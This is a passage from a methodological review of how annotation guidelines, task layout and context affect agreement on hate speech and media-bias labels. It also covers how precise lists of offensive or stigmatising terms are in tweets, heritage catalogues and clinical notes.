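The researchers then recruited 56 internet users to judge 20 tweets each and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 25 saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct, which bans attacking, threatening or promoting violence against people on grounds such as ethnicity or religion. They saw it at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition.

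| | With Twitter's rule | Without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets that Twitter should ban | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness (1 to 6) | 3.49 | 3.42 |

The definition did not consistently raise agreement, which ranged from α = 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions. The difference in how many tweets people called hate speech could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), but with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The difference over banning is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.01).

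People who saw the rule gave different answers to the first two questions in only 18 of 500 cases, and Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants brought their own opinions into line with the rule. But the rule came from Twitter and was worded as a prohibition, so someone who had just decided that a tweet broke it had little reason to say that Twitter should leave the tweet up. This group may have taken the second question to be about what Twitter's rules prohibited, while the other group answered according to what they thought the rules should prohibit.

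The definition seems to have had little effect on *which* tweets people found hateful. Across the 20 tweets, the share of one group that called a tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 with the share of the other. Given how much individuals disagreed, a correlation of roughly 0.86 to 0.92 would be expected from two groups of this size using the same standard. The definition also does not settle some hard cases. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money", which is a sweeping and perhaps unfair claim, but not clearly an attack.

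### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

Röttger and colleagues tested a much larger change in the instructions. They randomly divided 60 British crowd workers into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets in the same order. The tweets were hard cases, each of which had split three earlier annotators two to one.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' κ |
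|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | It must be abusive and target a protected group, or people for belonging to one | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Set personal feelings aside and apply the full written criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

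Like the second condition of the Dutch rule, the short definition requires a kind of harm and a specific target. The definition produced no more agreement than asking people what they felt, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. When the criteria are brief, people apparently rely on their own views even if the question asks them to apply a standard.

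κ was higher under the detailed guidelines because two workers disagreed on 6% of the posts, compared with 26% or 27% in the other groups. A change in the base rate can also raise κ without any improvement in judgement, but the published scores imply that the rarer of the two labels made up about 17% of answers under the detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other groups, so chance agreement barely changed.

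In the published prompts, only the group with detailed guidelines was asked for objective judgements. That request may have contributed to the gap, but it is unlikely to explain much of a gap this large.

The annotators were ordinary crowd workers with no reported training beyond the guidelines. Their κ of 0.78 is twice the α of 0.39 that BABE's trained students reached on news sentences. The texts and questions were too different for a direct comparison, but the result shows that people can agree closely about hate speech without being experts.

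### The same definitions on different screens

The layout of a task can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five versions of a task with 3,000 tweets. Every version had the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples. Each tweet received three sets of labels per version.

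| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers who first judged the whole batch for hate speech used that label a quarter more often than workers who saw both labels on one screen. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, possibly because workers ticked one box and moved on, or because seeing the labels side by side made them think harder about the distinction. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout, because it takes the fewest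 clicks.

For hate speech, the majority labels from any two layouts agreed with an α of only 0.48 to 0.60. We can't tell how much of this disagreement the layouts caused, because each layout had its own workers and Kern and colleagues did not run any layout twice with different people. The shares in the table are better evidence of layout's effect, since they average over about 180 workers per layout.

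The team also trained an early language model, BERT, on the labels from each version. The models agreed with one another about hate speech more than the majority labels had (α between 0.75 and 0.84), presumably because training smooths out some individual quirks. Models did no better on test labels from the version they were trained on than on test labels from the others.

None of the five layouts was clearly best, and Kern and colleagues suggest using several in the same project. A team that uses only one should at least report which one. Otherwise, the difference between 26.8% and 33.5% would look like a difference in the tweets or the annotators.

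### Telling annotators about the writer

Instructions can also supply facts that the text lacks. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find rude are harmless. A classifier trained for the paper on a widely used set of crowd labels flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users.

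They then asked crowd workers about 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw the dialect, as estimated by software, and a third saw that the writer was probably Black. These are the answers for tweets in African American English:

| | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to the worker: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offensive to the worker: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
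| Could offend anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |

Both kinds of information made workers less likely to think a tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race clearly changed whether they were offended themselves.

The information alone may not explain the effect. The instructions also said that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and the version about race included sample tweets by Black writers with the answer "not toxic". Workers may have understood the tweets better, or they may have followed the hint. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Each condition had different workers, but Sap and colleagues do not say that they assigned workers at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than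 the experiments above.

Other instructions can raise ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people prompted to draw on lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for a control group of 44. Their labels also varied more. The prompt seems to have affected people without the relevant experience at least as much (from 2.68 to 3.08) as those who had it (from 2.88 to 3.16). So it may have encouraged everyone to look harder for harm, as well as drawing out knowledge that only some had.

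### Three meanings of the same bias

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, ran the most direct test of how a written definition affects bias labels. They wanted to separate the effect of what the definition counts as bias from the effect of how much explanation it gives, because both usually change when a team rewrites its guidelines.

The researchers chose four categories of media bias and found three established concepts for each. Linguistic bias, for example, can mean loaded word choice, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels for people. They wrote a short and a long version of each definition, 24 texts in all. Each short version had one or two sentences and one example. Each long version explained the same concept further and gave three examples.

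The 354 participants were American crowd workers. Each read six of 300 news articles and rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that an article contained each category of bias. For each category, a participant saw only one of the six definitions, chosen at random, and could not have known that others existed. The study collected 8,496 ratings, with about seven people rating each article.

| Category | The three concepts | Average ratings | α within one definition |
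|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Loaded words; grammar that hides who acted; demeaning labels | 3.77; 3.40; 2.97 | 0.17 |
| Gender | One gender more visible; stereotyped traits; irrelevant focus on looks or family | 2.33; 2.02; 2.03 | 0.11 |
| Political | Slanted praise and blame; selective choice of issues; one-sided framing | Largest gap 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Context | Missing facts; unequal treatment of sources; needless emotional detail | Largest gap 0.21 | 0.18 |

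The concept made a detectable difference in all four categories and a large one for linguistic bias. It explains only 4.4% of the variation in individual ratings of linguistic bias, but it could still change a dataset considerably. Suppose a team counts a rating of 4 or more as "biased" and the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. For the same 300 articles, about 57% of linguistic bias ratings would then count as "biased" under the definition based on loaded words, but only 36% under the one based on demeaning labels.

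The length of the definition mattered much less. Longer definitions raised the average rating for linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50 and had no detectable effect in the other three categories. Agreement among people given the same definition was α = 0.40 for the long versions and 0.35 for the short ones.

Wessel and colleagues could calculate agreement only for the 15% of article and definition pairs that more than one person had rated. α was 0.39 over all four categories together but below 0.20 in three of them separately. Pooling the categories probably raises α because people generally saw more context bias than gender bias, and this shared pattern counts as agreement even when they disagreed about particular articles. The low α for gender bias may partly be a version of the rare-label effect, since the average rating was only 2.12, which left little variation for people to agree about.

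#### Borderline articles and readers' politics

Ratings changed most between definitions for articles with averages between 3 and 4, except for context bias. Wessel and colleagues conclude that definitions matter most in borderline cases. That is plausible, but part of the pattern results from how averages work. An article can average close to 1 only if it gets low ratings under nearly every definition, while an article rated 1, 3 and 5 under different definitions averages 3 and counts as borderline because its ratings varied. Most article-definition pairs also had only one reader, so part of the variation comes from differences between readers.

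Participants' politics and attitudes to gender had little effect once the researchers took the definitions into account. They found that each effect was within 0.10 points on the six-point scale. If that limit applies to each step of the eight-point political scale, people at opposite ends could still differ by up to 0.7 points, nearly as much as the gap between the concepts of linguistic bias. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, by contrast, people had no definition of toxicity, and their beliefs were closely linked to their ratings. A definition may reduce the influence of such beliefs, although the two studies also used very different texts.

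Annotators who felt sure of their answers gave more extreme ratings, but they did not agree more with other annotators. Giving more weight to confident annotators would therefore favour extreme ratings, which aren't necessarily more reliable.

### Language models follow the wording more closely

Wessel and colleagues gave the same task to four language models, each of which rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions. They released these 28,800 ratings with the human ones as the Multi-Definition Bias Detection Dataset (MUDD). The table gives the largest difference in average rating between two concepts in the same category. (The human figures for linguistic and gender bias are slightly larger than the averages above imply.)

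| | Linguistic | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The models shifted more than people in every case except Llama on gender bias, where it gave nearly every article the lowest rating and so had no room to shift.

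Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task and notice related problems that their definition doesn't mention, while models follow the definition as written. People may also have paid less attention to the definition. Models receive it with every article. People could reopen it while rating, but did so in only about 21% of cases for linguistic and context bias and 6.5% for the other two types.

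This literalness is useful if a team wants to apply a particular definition, but it is a drawback if the team wants to learn what ordinary readers would call biased. It also makes the models' labels more sensitive to errors in the definition. The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so it was little help in detecting this problem.

Small changes to the task affect models too. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the 3,000 tweets from the layout experiment. They kept the definitions fixed but tested 12 task designs, for instance asking about one tweet at a time or six together. When a model repeated the same task, the median agreement between its labels was κ = 0.91. The median fell to 0.76 across designs and was 0.54 against the human majority. Adding a request for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labelled offensive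 by 2.3 percentage points.

Label shares varied more across designs for the models (a standard deviation of about 5.6 points) than across layouts for people (2.7 to 3.3 points). The comparison is approximate because Reiter and colleagues did not give the models the five layouts that people had used. The choice of model mattered even more. On the same tweets, GPT-5.4 labelled an average of 18.6% as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

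### Why detail helped in one experiment and not in the other

In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised agreement between annotators from κ = 0.15 to 0.78. In one by Wessel and colleagues, longer definitions raised it only from α = 0.35 to 0.40. The results probably differ because the extra text served a different purpose in each experiment.

Wessel and colleagues kept edge cases and negative examples out of the long versions so that only the amount of explanation would change. The short definition of loaded word choice contrasts police who "dispersed the crowd" with police who "crushed a mob". The long one adds a senator who "attacked" a proposal and "agitators" who "swarmed" the courthouse steps. A reader who understood the first example would probably have judged the other two the same way without help. None of these examples shows whether a loaded word counts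 when the journalist is quoting a witness, or whether "mob" is fair if the crowd was setting fire to cars, so two people who understand the definition can still disagree about those cases.

Guidelines for prescriptive annotation are supposed to settle such questions in advance. Röttger and colleagues write that such guidelines would ideally "provide a clear judgment on every possible entry", while accepting that no real document can. If their own guidelines came close to that ideal, they left workers far fewer decisions to make for themselves. This may also explain why neither Twitter's rule nor the two-part definition clearly improved agreement, since both named a concept but left the hard cases open.

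An experiment with images offers some indirect support. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, borrowed the legal distinction between rules and standards. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard. They randomly gave 307 annotators clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards. People with clear rules were 14% more accurate than people with standards, whereas a bonus for accuracy improved results by only 3%. Laux and colleagues suggest that people who have only a standard may invent a simple rule of their own, such as treating every picture of a bleeding person as violent. If each annotator invents a different rule, they will agree less often.

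Nobody in these studies tested this explanation on biased text, and the two experiments differ in other ways that could matter:

- Röttger and colleagues asked for a yes or no about a tweet, while Wessel and colleagues asked for a rating of a whole article.
- The question in the media-bias experiment began "In my opinion", which invites personal judgement however long the definition is. The workers with detailed guidelines on hate speech had instructions to set their feelings aside.
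- Wessel and colleagues' participants seldom reopened the definitions, so they may have forgotten the additional examples or never read them carefully.

A direct test would add a third version of each definition to the media-bias experiment. This version would be as long as the existing long one, but with decisions on hard cases instead of the extra examples. If agreement rose sharply for that version alone, the explanation would be right.

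### Would experts respond in the same way?

Most participants in these experiments were not specialists. Ross and colleagues recruited internet users, and the other researchers recruited crowd workers. The only comparison with people who knew the subject is informal. Ross and colleagues agreed with one another slightly more (α = 0.38) than their participants did, but they had labelled a different and larger set of tweets.

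Experts could respond less to new guidelines because they already have their own definition, as with the Edinburgh annotator who used "empowering" for women's honours. Or they could respond more, if their knowledge helps them apply a rule to cases its writers did not foresee. For the Dutch civil servants, we can't tell whether decisions on words like "parents" would have raised κ to 0.5 or to 0.8.

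Many of these studies also share a source of texts. Röttger, Kern and Reiter and their colleagues all took their tweets from a collection of about 25,000, which Thomas Davidson and colleagues gathered by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. Sap and colleagues also drew on it. Guidelines may work better on short posts full of insults than on ministerial prose, where much of the possible bias lies in what a sentence leaves out.

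### What a κ of 0.78 shows

The score shows that 20 people who read the same instructions mostly reached the same conclusions. Because the instructions were assigned at random, we also know that they produced most of that agreement. Neither finding establishes that the annotators marked the right posts as hateful.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that a keyword count is easy to repeat exactly but usually misses much of the concept it is meant to measure. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model rated the same documents five times, with a correlation of at least 0.994 between runs. The paper still treats the meaning of those ratings as an open question.

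The media-bias experiment shows how two reliable datasets could contradict each other. One of Wessel and colleagues' examples, "Disability benefits were cut by 8%", is biased under the definition about grammar because it hides who made the cut, but it is not biased under the definition about labels, since it contains no demeaning label. If two teams each turned a different one of these definitions into detailed guidelines and reached a κ of 0.78, they would give the sentence opposite labels, and their agreement scores would not show which team had the better concept of linguistic bias.

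Harvey and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence that would tell us more. Discriminant validity concerns whether labels correlate with something they shouldn't measure. Sap and colleagues in effect tested this on Davidson's original labels and found a correlation with African American English of 0.42 for "offensive" but close to zero for "hate speech". Predictive validity concerns whether labels predict something they should, such as which posts members of the targeted group would report. Röttger and colleagues have released their labels, so other researchers could test them for discriminant validity. If workers with the detailed guidelines marked harmless posts in one dialect more often than similar posts in another, high agreement would make the problem worse, because almost everyone would make the same mistake.

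### The case for and against prescriptive guidelines

The strongest practical argument for prescriptive guidelines is consistency. If software flags officials' writing, two officials who write the same sentence should get the same result, and that result should not depend on which annotator labelled a similar sentence years earlier. Workers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment contradicted each other on more than a quarter of the posts when they relied on personal judgement or a short definition.

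Written guidelines are also much easier to challenge than the unstated opinions of 14 volunteers. Röttger and colleagues point out that readers can review a stated belief and dispute it. For example, an official who thinks "influx of refugees" is a neutral description can object to a guideline that calls it biased, and the team can defend the guideline or change it.

However, this advantage depends on the guidelines being published. Laux and colleagues describe how Facebook published general standards for its users but gave moderators more detailed instructions that were not public, so the public could argue about the vague standards but not the instructions that decisions depended on. Röttger and colleagues mention that a whistleblower later gave the press 300 pages of the company's guidelines. A dataset published with only a one-paragraph definition has the same weakness if its annotators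 worked from a longer manual.

The main objection is that the people the texts describe may have no say in the guidelines, which have to settle whether reclaimed slurs count, or whether a word like "parents" excludes other carers. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge the danger of disregarding minority beliefs. When annotators give personal judgements, a minority view remains in the data as a dissenting label, but it disappears under successful prescriptive guidelines because annotators apply the rule even if they disagree with it. κ cannot show whether they were persuaded by the rule or only obeyed it.

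Guidelines also make mistakes uniform. When annotators judge for themselves, some of their errors point in different directions and partly cancel out. An error in the guidelines pushes every label in the same direction, so adding annotators won't reveal it.

The legal distinction between rules and standards suggests that a team can use both. Rules are worth writing when cases are frequent and alike, while standards suit cases that are rare and varied. A ministry could write firm rules for prohibited terms, including how to treat quotations and the titles of laws. For context-sensitive terms, it could provide decisions on the common uses, ask several people to judge the rest, and keep their votes. It would still have to decide who writes the rules, and it would learn more by consulting migrants or people with disabilities before the labelling than by asking them afterwards to apply rules they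 did not help write.

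## Studies of listed words in real use

A rule that prohibits certain terms outright is accurate only if those terms are harmful in nearly every sentence that contains them. Researchers can check this by searching real texts for the listed words and asking people to judge each match. The share of matches that people judge harmful is the list's precision. If precision is close to 100%, the list can replace a human reader, but if it is low, the list can only be used to find sentences for people to read.

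### Early evidence from Twitter

Several of the experiments on instructions drew on tweets that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. The researchers randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets containing a term listed on Hatebase, a website where internet users report hateful words. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hate speech, or as neither. The researchers instructed them that no word, however offensive, was enough by itself to make a tweet hate speech.

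A majority of the workers chose "hate speech" for only 5% of the tweets, and the choice was unanimous for 1.3%. They labelled another 76% offensive and 17% neither. The list's precision was therefore about 5% for hate speech and 81% for language that is at least offensive. Some entries, such as "bird" and "charlie", are seldom hateful. Other matches were lines from rap songs.

The workers sometimes reacted to the word despite their instructions. They labelled the tweet "Why no boycott of racist 'redskins'?" as hate speech, although it objected to the name of a football team. Davidson and colleagues suspect that they had skimmed it and noticed the slur. If many labels arose in this way, even 5% is too high. The workers also missed some real hate speech, which lowers the figure. Davidson and colleagues recommend that anyone who must use a list choose a short one with higher precision, although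 it will miss more hate speech.

### A vocabulary that explains words

Museums and archives have an extra reason not to simply ban offensive words. Their catalogues preserve old descriptions, and replacing an offensive word can hide how people once treated a group. The EU-funded project DE-BIAS therefore built a vocabulary that explains such words to readers. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes the vocabulary and the software that uses it.

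The vocabulary contains 687 terms in English, German, Dutch, French and Italian. Its editors consulted more than 170 sources and held 12 workshops with over 60 members of affected communities and their allies. Jewish communities discussed German terms, LGBTQIA+ communities discussed English and Italian ones, and Dutch and French speakers discussed migration and colonial history. Each group examined only its own theme in depth, so Italian terms about colonialism, for example, did not get the same review.

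An entry explains in a few sentences where a word comes from and why people object to it, and often suggests alternatives. Workshop participants preferred explaining words to replacing them, because this keeps past discrimination visible. On Europeana, a website that brings together European collections, readers see the original description with the word highlighted and the explanation beside it. The software has processed more than 7.9 million older records and added about 77,000 explanations, roughly one per hundred records.

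About a quarter of the terms also have harmless uses. "Race", for instance, can mean a supposed division of humanity or a running event. The software searches for listed words, then discards those that are part of a name, such as the Italian surname Sordo, which also means "deaf". For the ambiguous terms, a language model uses the surrounding text to classify each use as derogatory or not.

In a test with 145 heritage professionals, community members and other specialists, simple matching had a precision of 0.70, and adding the two checks raised it to 0.87. If the checks discarded no correct matches, they removed about two thirds of the false alarms. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues did not measure how many harmful uses the software missed, so it is unknown how many the checks wrongly discarded. Participants also voted on matches the software had already flagged, which may have made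 them more likely to agree with it.

The best of seven language models had a precision of about 0.97 in French and Italian but only 0.76 in Dutch. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues attribute this partly to the high number of ambiguous Dutch terms and partly to the models' weaker Dutch. A list translated into another language may not work as well as the original.

### Museum terms in public databases

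In *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used*, Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen (2023) searched for 75 English and 82 Dutch terms from *Words Matter*, the museum guide that also supplied many of the Dutch government keywords. They searched Wikidata (a public database that volunteers edit), a Getty thesaurus for describing art, and two dictionaries that researchers use to build language software. They found about 203,000 English and 47,000 Dutch matches.

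Many uses of the listed words had nothing to do with people. "Primitive" appears in "primitive society" but also in the programming term "primitive data type". "Colored" presents a different problem. Of 9,665 English Wikidata titles containing it, 8,552 belong to archival records about soldiers of the American Civil War era, from units such as the 1st US Colored Infantry. The word does refer to race here, so a check of its meaning would flag it. But it is part of a regiment's official name, and changing it would make the record harder to find.

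To find more relevant matches, Nesterov and colleagues compared the words around each term with descriptions of its contentious meaning and kept up to ten matches per term from each database. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 240 matches and judged 72% relevant. Their agreement (α = 0.80) was far higher than the Dutch civil servants' (κ = 0.35), probably because it is easier to decide which meaning a word has than whether a sentence is unfair to someone.

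Only 21 of the 657 Wikidata entries with a listed term in the main title had any sign that the term was offensive or outdated. Even if just 72% of the entries used the term in its contentious sense, only about 4% of those would have such a sign. In the Getty thesaurus, 14 of 91 entries had one.

### Clinical notes as a worked case

Doctors' notes contain few slurs, but ordinary words in them can cast doubt on a patient. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of the word "claims" from a dataset of 5,201 passages from medical records. "The patient claims to brush their teeth 2x daily" suggests that the doctor may not believe the patient, while "Unable to track down insurance claims" refers to paperwork. Software could separate these two by grammar, since "claims" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. But grammar isn't always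 enough, because "claims" is also a verb in "the patient claims disability benefits", which casts no doubt on the patient.

In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) had words and passages judged separately. They collected 62 terms from earlier research, leaving out terms for particular social groups. Four people with medical backgrounds rated each term from 1 to 5 on whether it was stigmatising and, separately, on whether it was privileging, as "pleasant" and "compliant" may be. The raters were a trainee specialist in high-risk pregnancy, a nurse practitioner, a doctoral student in nursing and a medical student. The researchers kept the 55 terms with a strong enough average rating on either scale.

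Three annotators with clinical expertise then labelled passages containing these terms as stigmatising, privileging or neutral. They labelled 1,015 passages from obstetric and gynaecological notes at a New York hospital system and 275 from discharge notes at a Boston hospital.

| Judgement | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|
| Is the term stigmatising? | 0.77 |
| Is the term privileging? | 0.40 |
| How does the passage use the term? | 0.86 |

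(AC2 is a relative of the AC1 coefficient, so these values are not directly comparable with κ.)

Context seems to have made the task easier, and the instructions probably helped too. They told annotators to choose "neutral" whenever the term referred to someone other than the patient or belonged to standard text. These are questions of fact, so agreement on them should be high, as it is when annotators only have to spot a prohibited word. The agreement score of 0.86 also comes from only 100 of the New York passages, so agreement on the Boston notes is unknown.

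Overall, 54% of the New York passages and 60% of the Boston ones were neutral. The raters had considered "happy" privileging, but it received all three labels in the New York notes. It was privileging when a patient "is happy to go home today", stigmatising when a patient was "just not happy" with her room, and neutral in "happy to cover regional analgesia" because it described a doctor. "Difficult" was neutral in "a difficult extraction" but stigmatising in "a difficult historian", medical jargon for a patient who gives a confusing account of an illness.

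Landi and colleagues also compared fine-tuning a language model to label the passages (training it further on labelled examples) with prompting one (giving it instructions and perhaps a few examples). A small fine-tuned model, GatorTron, reached an F1 of 0.96 on the New York notes, compared with 0.87 for the best prompted model, which was about 200 times larger. On the Boston notes, the same fine-tuned model scored only 0.66 and the same prompted model 0.62, with overlapping margins of error, so fine-tuning helped mainly with notes like those in the training data. The prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better.

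The type of ward may explain some of the drop. In the dataset Drenkow and colleagues examined, the labels were more closely associated with medical specialty than with the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model could therefore learn which wards tend to produce stigmatising notes and rely less on how a particular doctor uses a word.

### How precise are the lists?

These studies and the Dutch government dataset make a rough comparison possible.

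| Listed words | What the label records | Share of matches with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase terms in tweets | Hate speech | 5% |
| Hatebase terms in tweets | Hate speech or offensive language | 81% |
| Style-guide keywords in Dutch government documents | Bias | 25% |
| DE-BIAS terms in heritage records | Derogatory use | 70% |
| Clinical terms, New York | Stigmatising use | 19% |
| Clinical terms, Boston | Stigmatising use | 27% |

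The figures in the table can't be used to rank the lists because the samples were drawn differently. The DE-BIAS test and the Boston sample gave rare terms much more weight than they have in ordinary text, while the tweets were a random sample of matches. Even the highest figure means that about one match in five lacks the label, so a program that labelled every match as biased would make many mistakes with any of these lists.

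Averages can hide a few words that are nearly always harmful, and these are the natural candidates for a prohibited list. In the New York notes, every passage with "angry" was stigmatising. But half of the terms that appeared in those notes had five matches or fewer, too few to show that a word is always harmful. If a word were harmful in only 55% of its uses, five randomly chosen sentences would still all be harmful about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that a word is harmful in at least 95% of its uses, a team would need 59 harmful sentences in a row. Twelve of the Dutch keywords occur ten times or fewer in the final dataset, so the data cannot justify a ban on any of them. A ban would need other grounds, such as objections from the people the word describes.

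### Reclaimed words

Even slurs are not always safe entries for a prohibited list, because some members of the groups they insult have reclaimed them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied a slur for gay men, the n-word and the b-word. They recruited 21 annotators from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities through networks for AI researchers. Each annotator judged 100 online texts containing one slur used against their own group.

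The annotators answered some questions twice, or under a stated assumption, because the texts did not show who had written them. They decided whether moderation software should report a text as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not. Agreement (α) was low throughout:

| Question | Slur for gay men | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
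| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| If the author is a member, what kind of reclamation is it? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The negative value may be another case of the rare-label effect, if annotators wanted nearly every outsider's use of the n-word reported. The low scores elsewhere are harder to explain, because the researchers had chosen texts that a toxicity classifier rated as either highly toxic or not toxic, which should have left out many borderline cases. However, the annotators had no training, and some found it hard to imagine a member of the group writing certain texts. Better instructions might have reduced the disagreement.

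Interviews with seven annotators suggest that some disagreement would remain even among annotators who share a group membership. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the slur for gay men because it seemed to belong to a different community. Others had grown up outside the United States, where the words had different histories. Interviewees also noticed that older people used the b-word mostly as an insult, while younger people were more likely to reclaim it. The interviewees were few and had similar professional backgrounds, so the study can't show how common each view is.

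A universal "prohibited" label, which counts every text with a listed slur as biased, would make annotators agree almost perfectly but hide disagreement among the people it is meant to protect about which texts to report. Chance and colleagues found a similar problem in Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxic comments, which in effect treated Black writers as outsiders. For texts with the n-word, its scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the text by an average of 0.14 when the author was an outsider and 0.42 when the author was Black.

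An exemption for reclaimed uses would require knowing who wrote each text. Chance and colleagues oppose software that guesses a writer's identity because it would support surveillance. Their two-part question avoids guessing, but it produces two labels per text, and a moderator still has to choose one.

This is less of an obstacle for a ministry, which can reasonably forbid a slur in its own prose because an official writing on behalf of the state is not reclaiming it. But a ban justified this way depends on who is writing and for what purpose, so it does not support the Dutch guidelines' claim that prohibited terms are "universally inappropriate". It would be wrong to apply the ban to a letter in which a citizen describes himself.

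*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can agree about some parts of the context and not others. The researchers collected sentences with queer slang, including many everyday words such as "mother" and "read". About 15% of the terms came from sources that describe them as slurs, derogatory or potentially offensive. For part of the dataset, 33 volunteers answered three questions, and the researchers compared some of their answers with the lead annotator's. Agreement (Gwet's AC1) was 0.79 on whether the word had its slang meaning, 0.66 on whether the sentence was harmful, and only 0.22 on whether the author belonged to the group. More text would probably help most with the first question, but it often can't show whether the author belongs to the group.

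### When the context is missing

Annotators need a way to record that they can't tell how a word is being used, such as a "needs context" label. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) used this label for 534 excerpts from peer reviews of language-technology papers, to study whether reviewers treated papers unfairly because of the language studied. A request for English experiments, for example, can't be judged on its own. It is unfair if the paper deals only with Korean grammar, but reasonable if the authors say that their method works in many languages.

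The annotators could open the full paper, the other reviews and the authors' replies. Only five excerpts were finally labelled "needs context", and the team excluded them. Agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.68, and removing five excerpts could hardly have affected it much. Access to the paper probably raised agreement more, but there was no comparison group without access. The annotators had also developed the guidelines together and revisited their labels, which may have raised agreement too.

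Exclusion has a much bigger effect when unclear cases are common. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 sentences and guess on 20 of them because they can't judge those without more context.

| | All 100 sentences | Without the 20 unclear ones |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "biased" | 17 | 12 |
| Only one marks "biased" | 18 | 8 |
| Neither marks "biased" | 65 | 60 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 90% |
| κ | 0.53 | 0.69 |

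Neither annotator has become better at the task. The share of sentences that each marks as biased also falls, from 26% to 20%, because each had guessed "biased" for half of the unclear ones. Anyone who later tests software on the remaining 80 sentences will not learn how it handles the other 20. Publishing the excluded sentences with their label would prevent this. Similarly, Veloso and colleagues leave 121 possibly harmful sentences by likely members of the community out of their public dataset of 3,405, but will share them on request.

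The treatment of doubtful cases can also decide how good a system looks. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, had three people label each text as hate speech, not hate speech or "unsure". They then scored the same English detection system in four ways:

| Treatment of texts with an "unsure" or a disagreement | Precision of the system |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority or the general leaning | 0.92 |
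| Leave them out | 0.97 |
| Count them as hate speech | 0.98 |
| Count them as not hate speech | 0.47 |

The gap between the last two rows means about half of the texts the system flagged were doubtful cases. Leaving them out gives an excellent score but removes the texts on which people most need help.

#### Exempting quotations

A second option is a rule for quotations. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and the Twitter user who attacked the name "redskins" was mentioning the word. Liartis and colleagues instruct their system to treat quotations as non-hateful. Miao and colleagues likewise exempt quotation and explanation from the rule on prohibited terms in their instructions for Dutch documents. This removes the conflict between the original dataset's definition and its formal rule.

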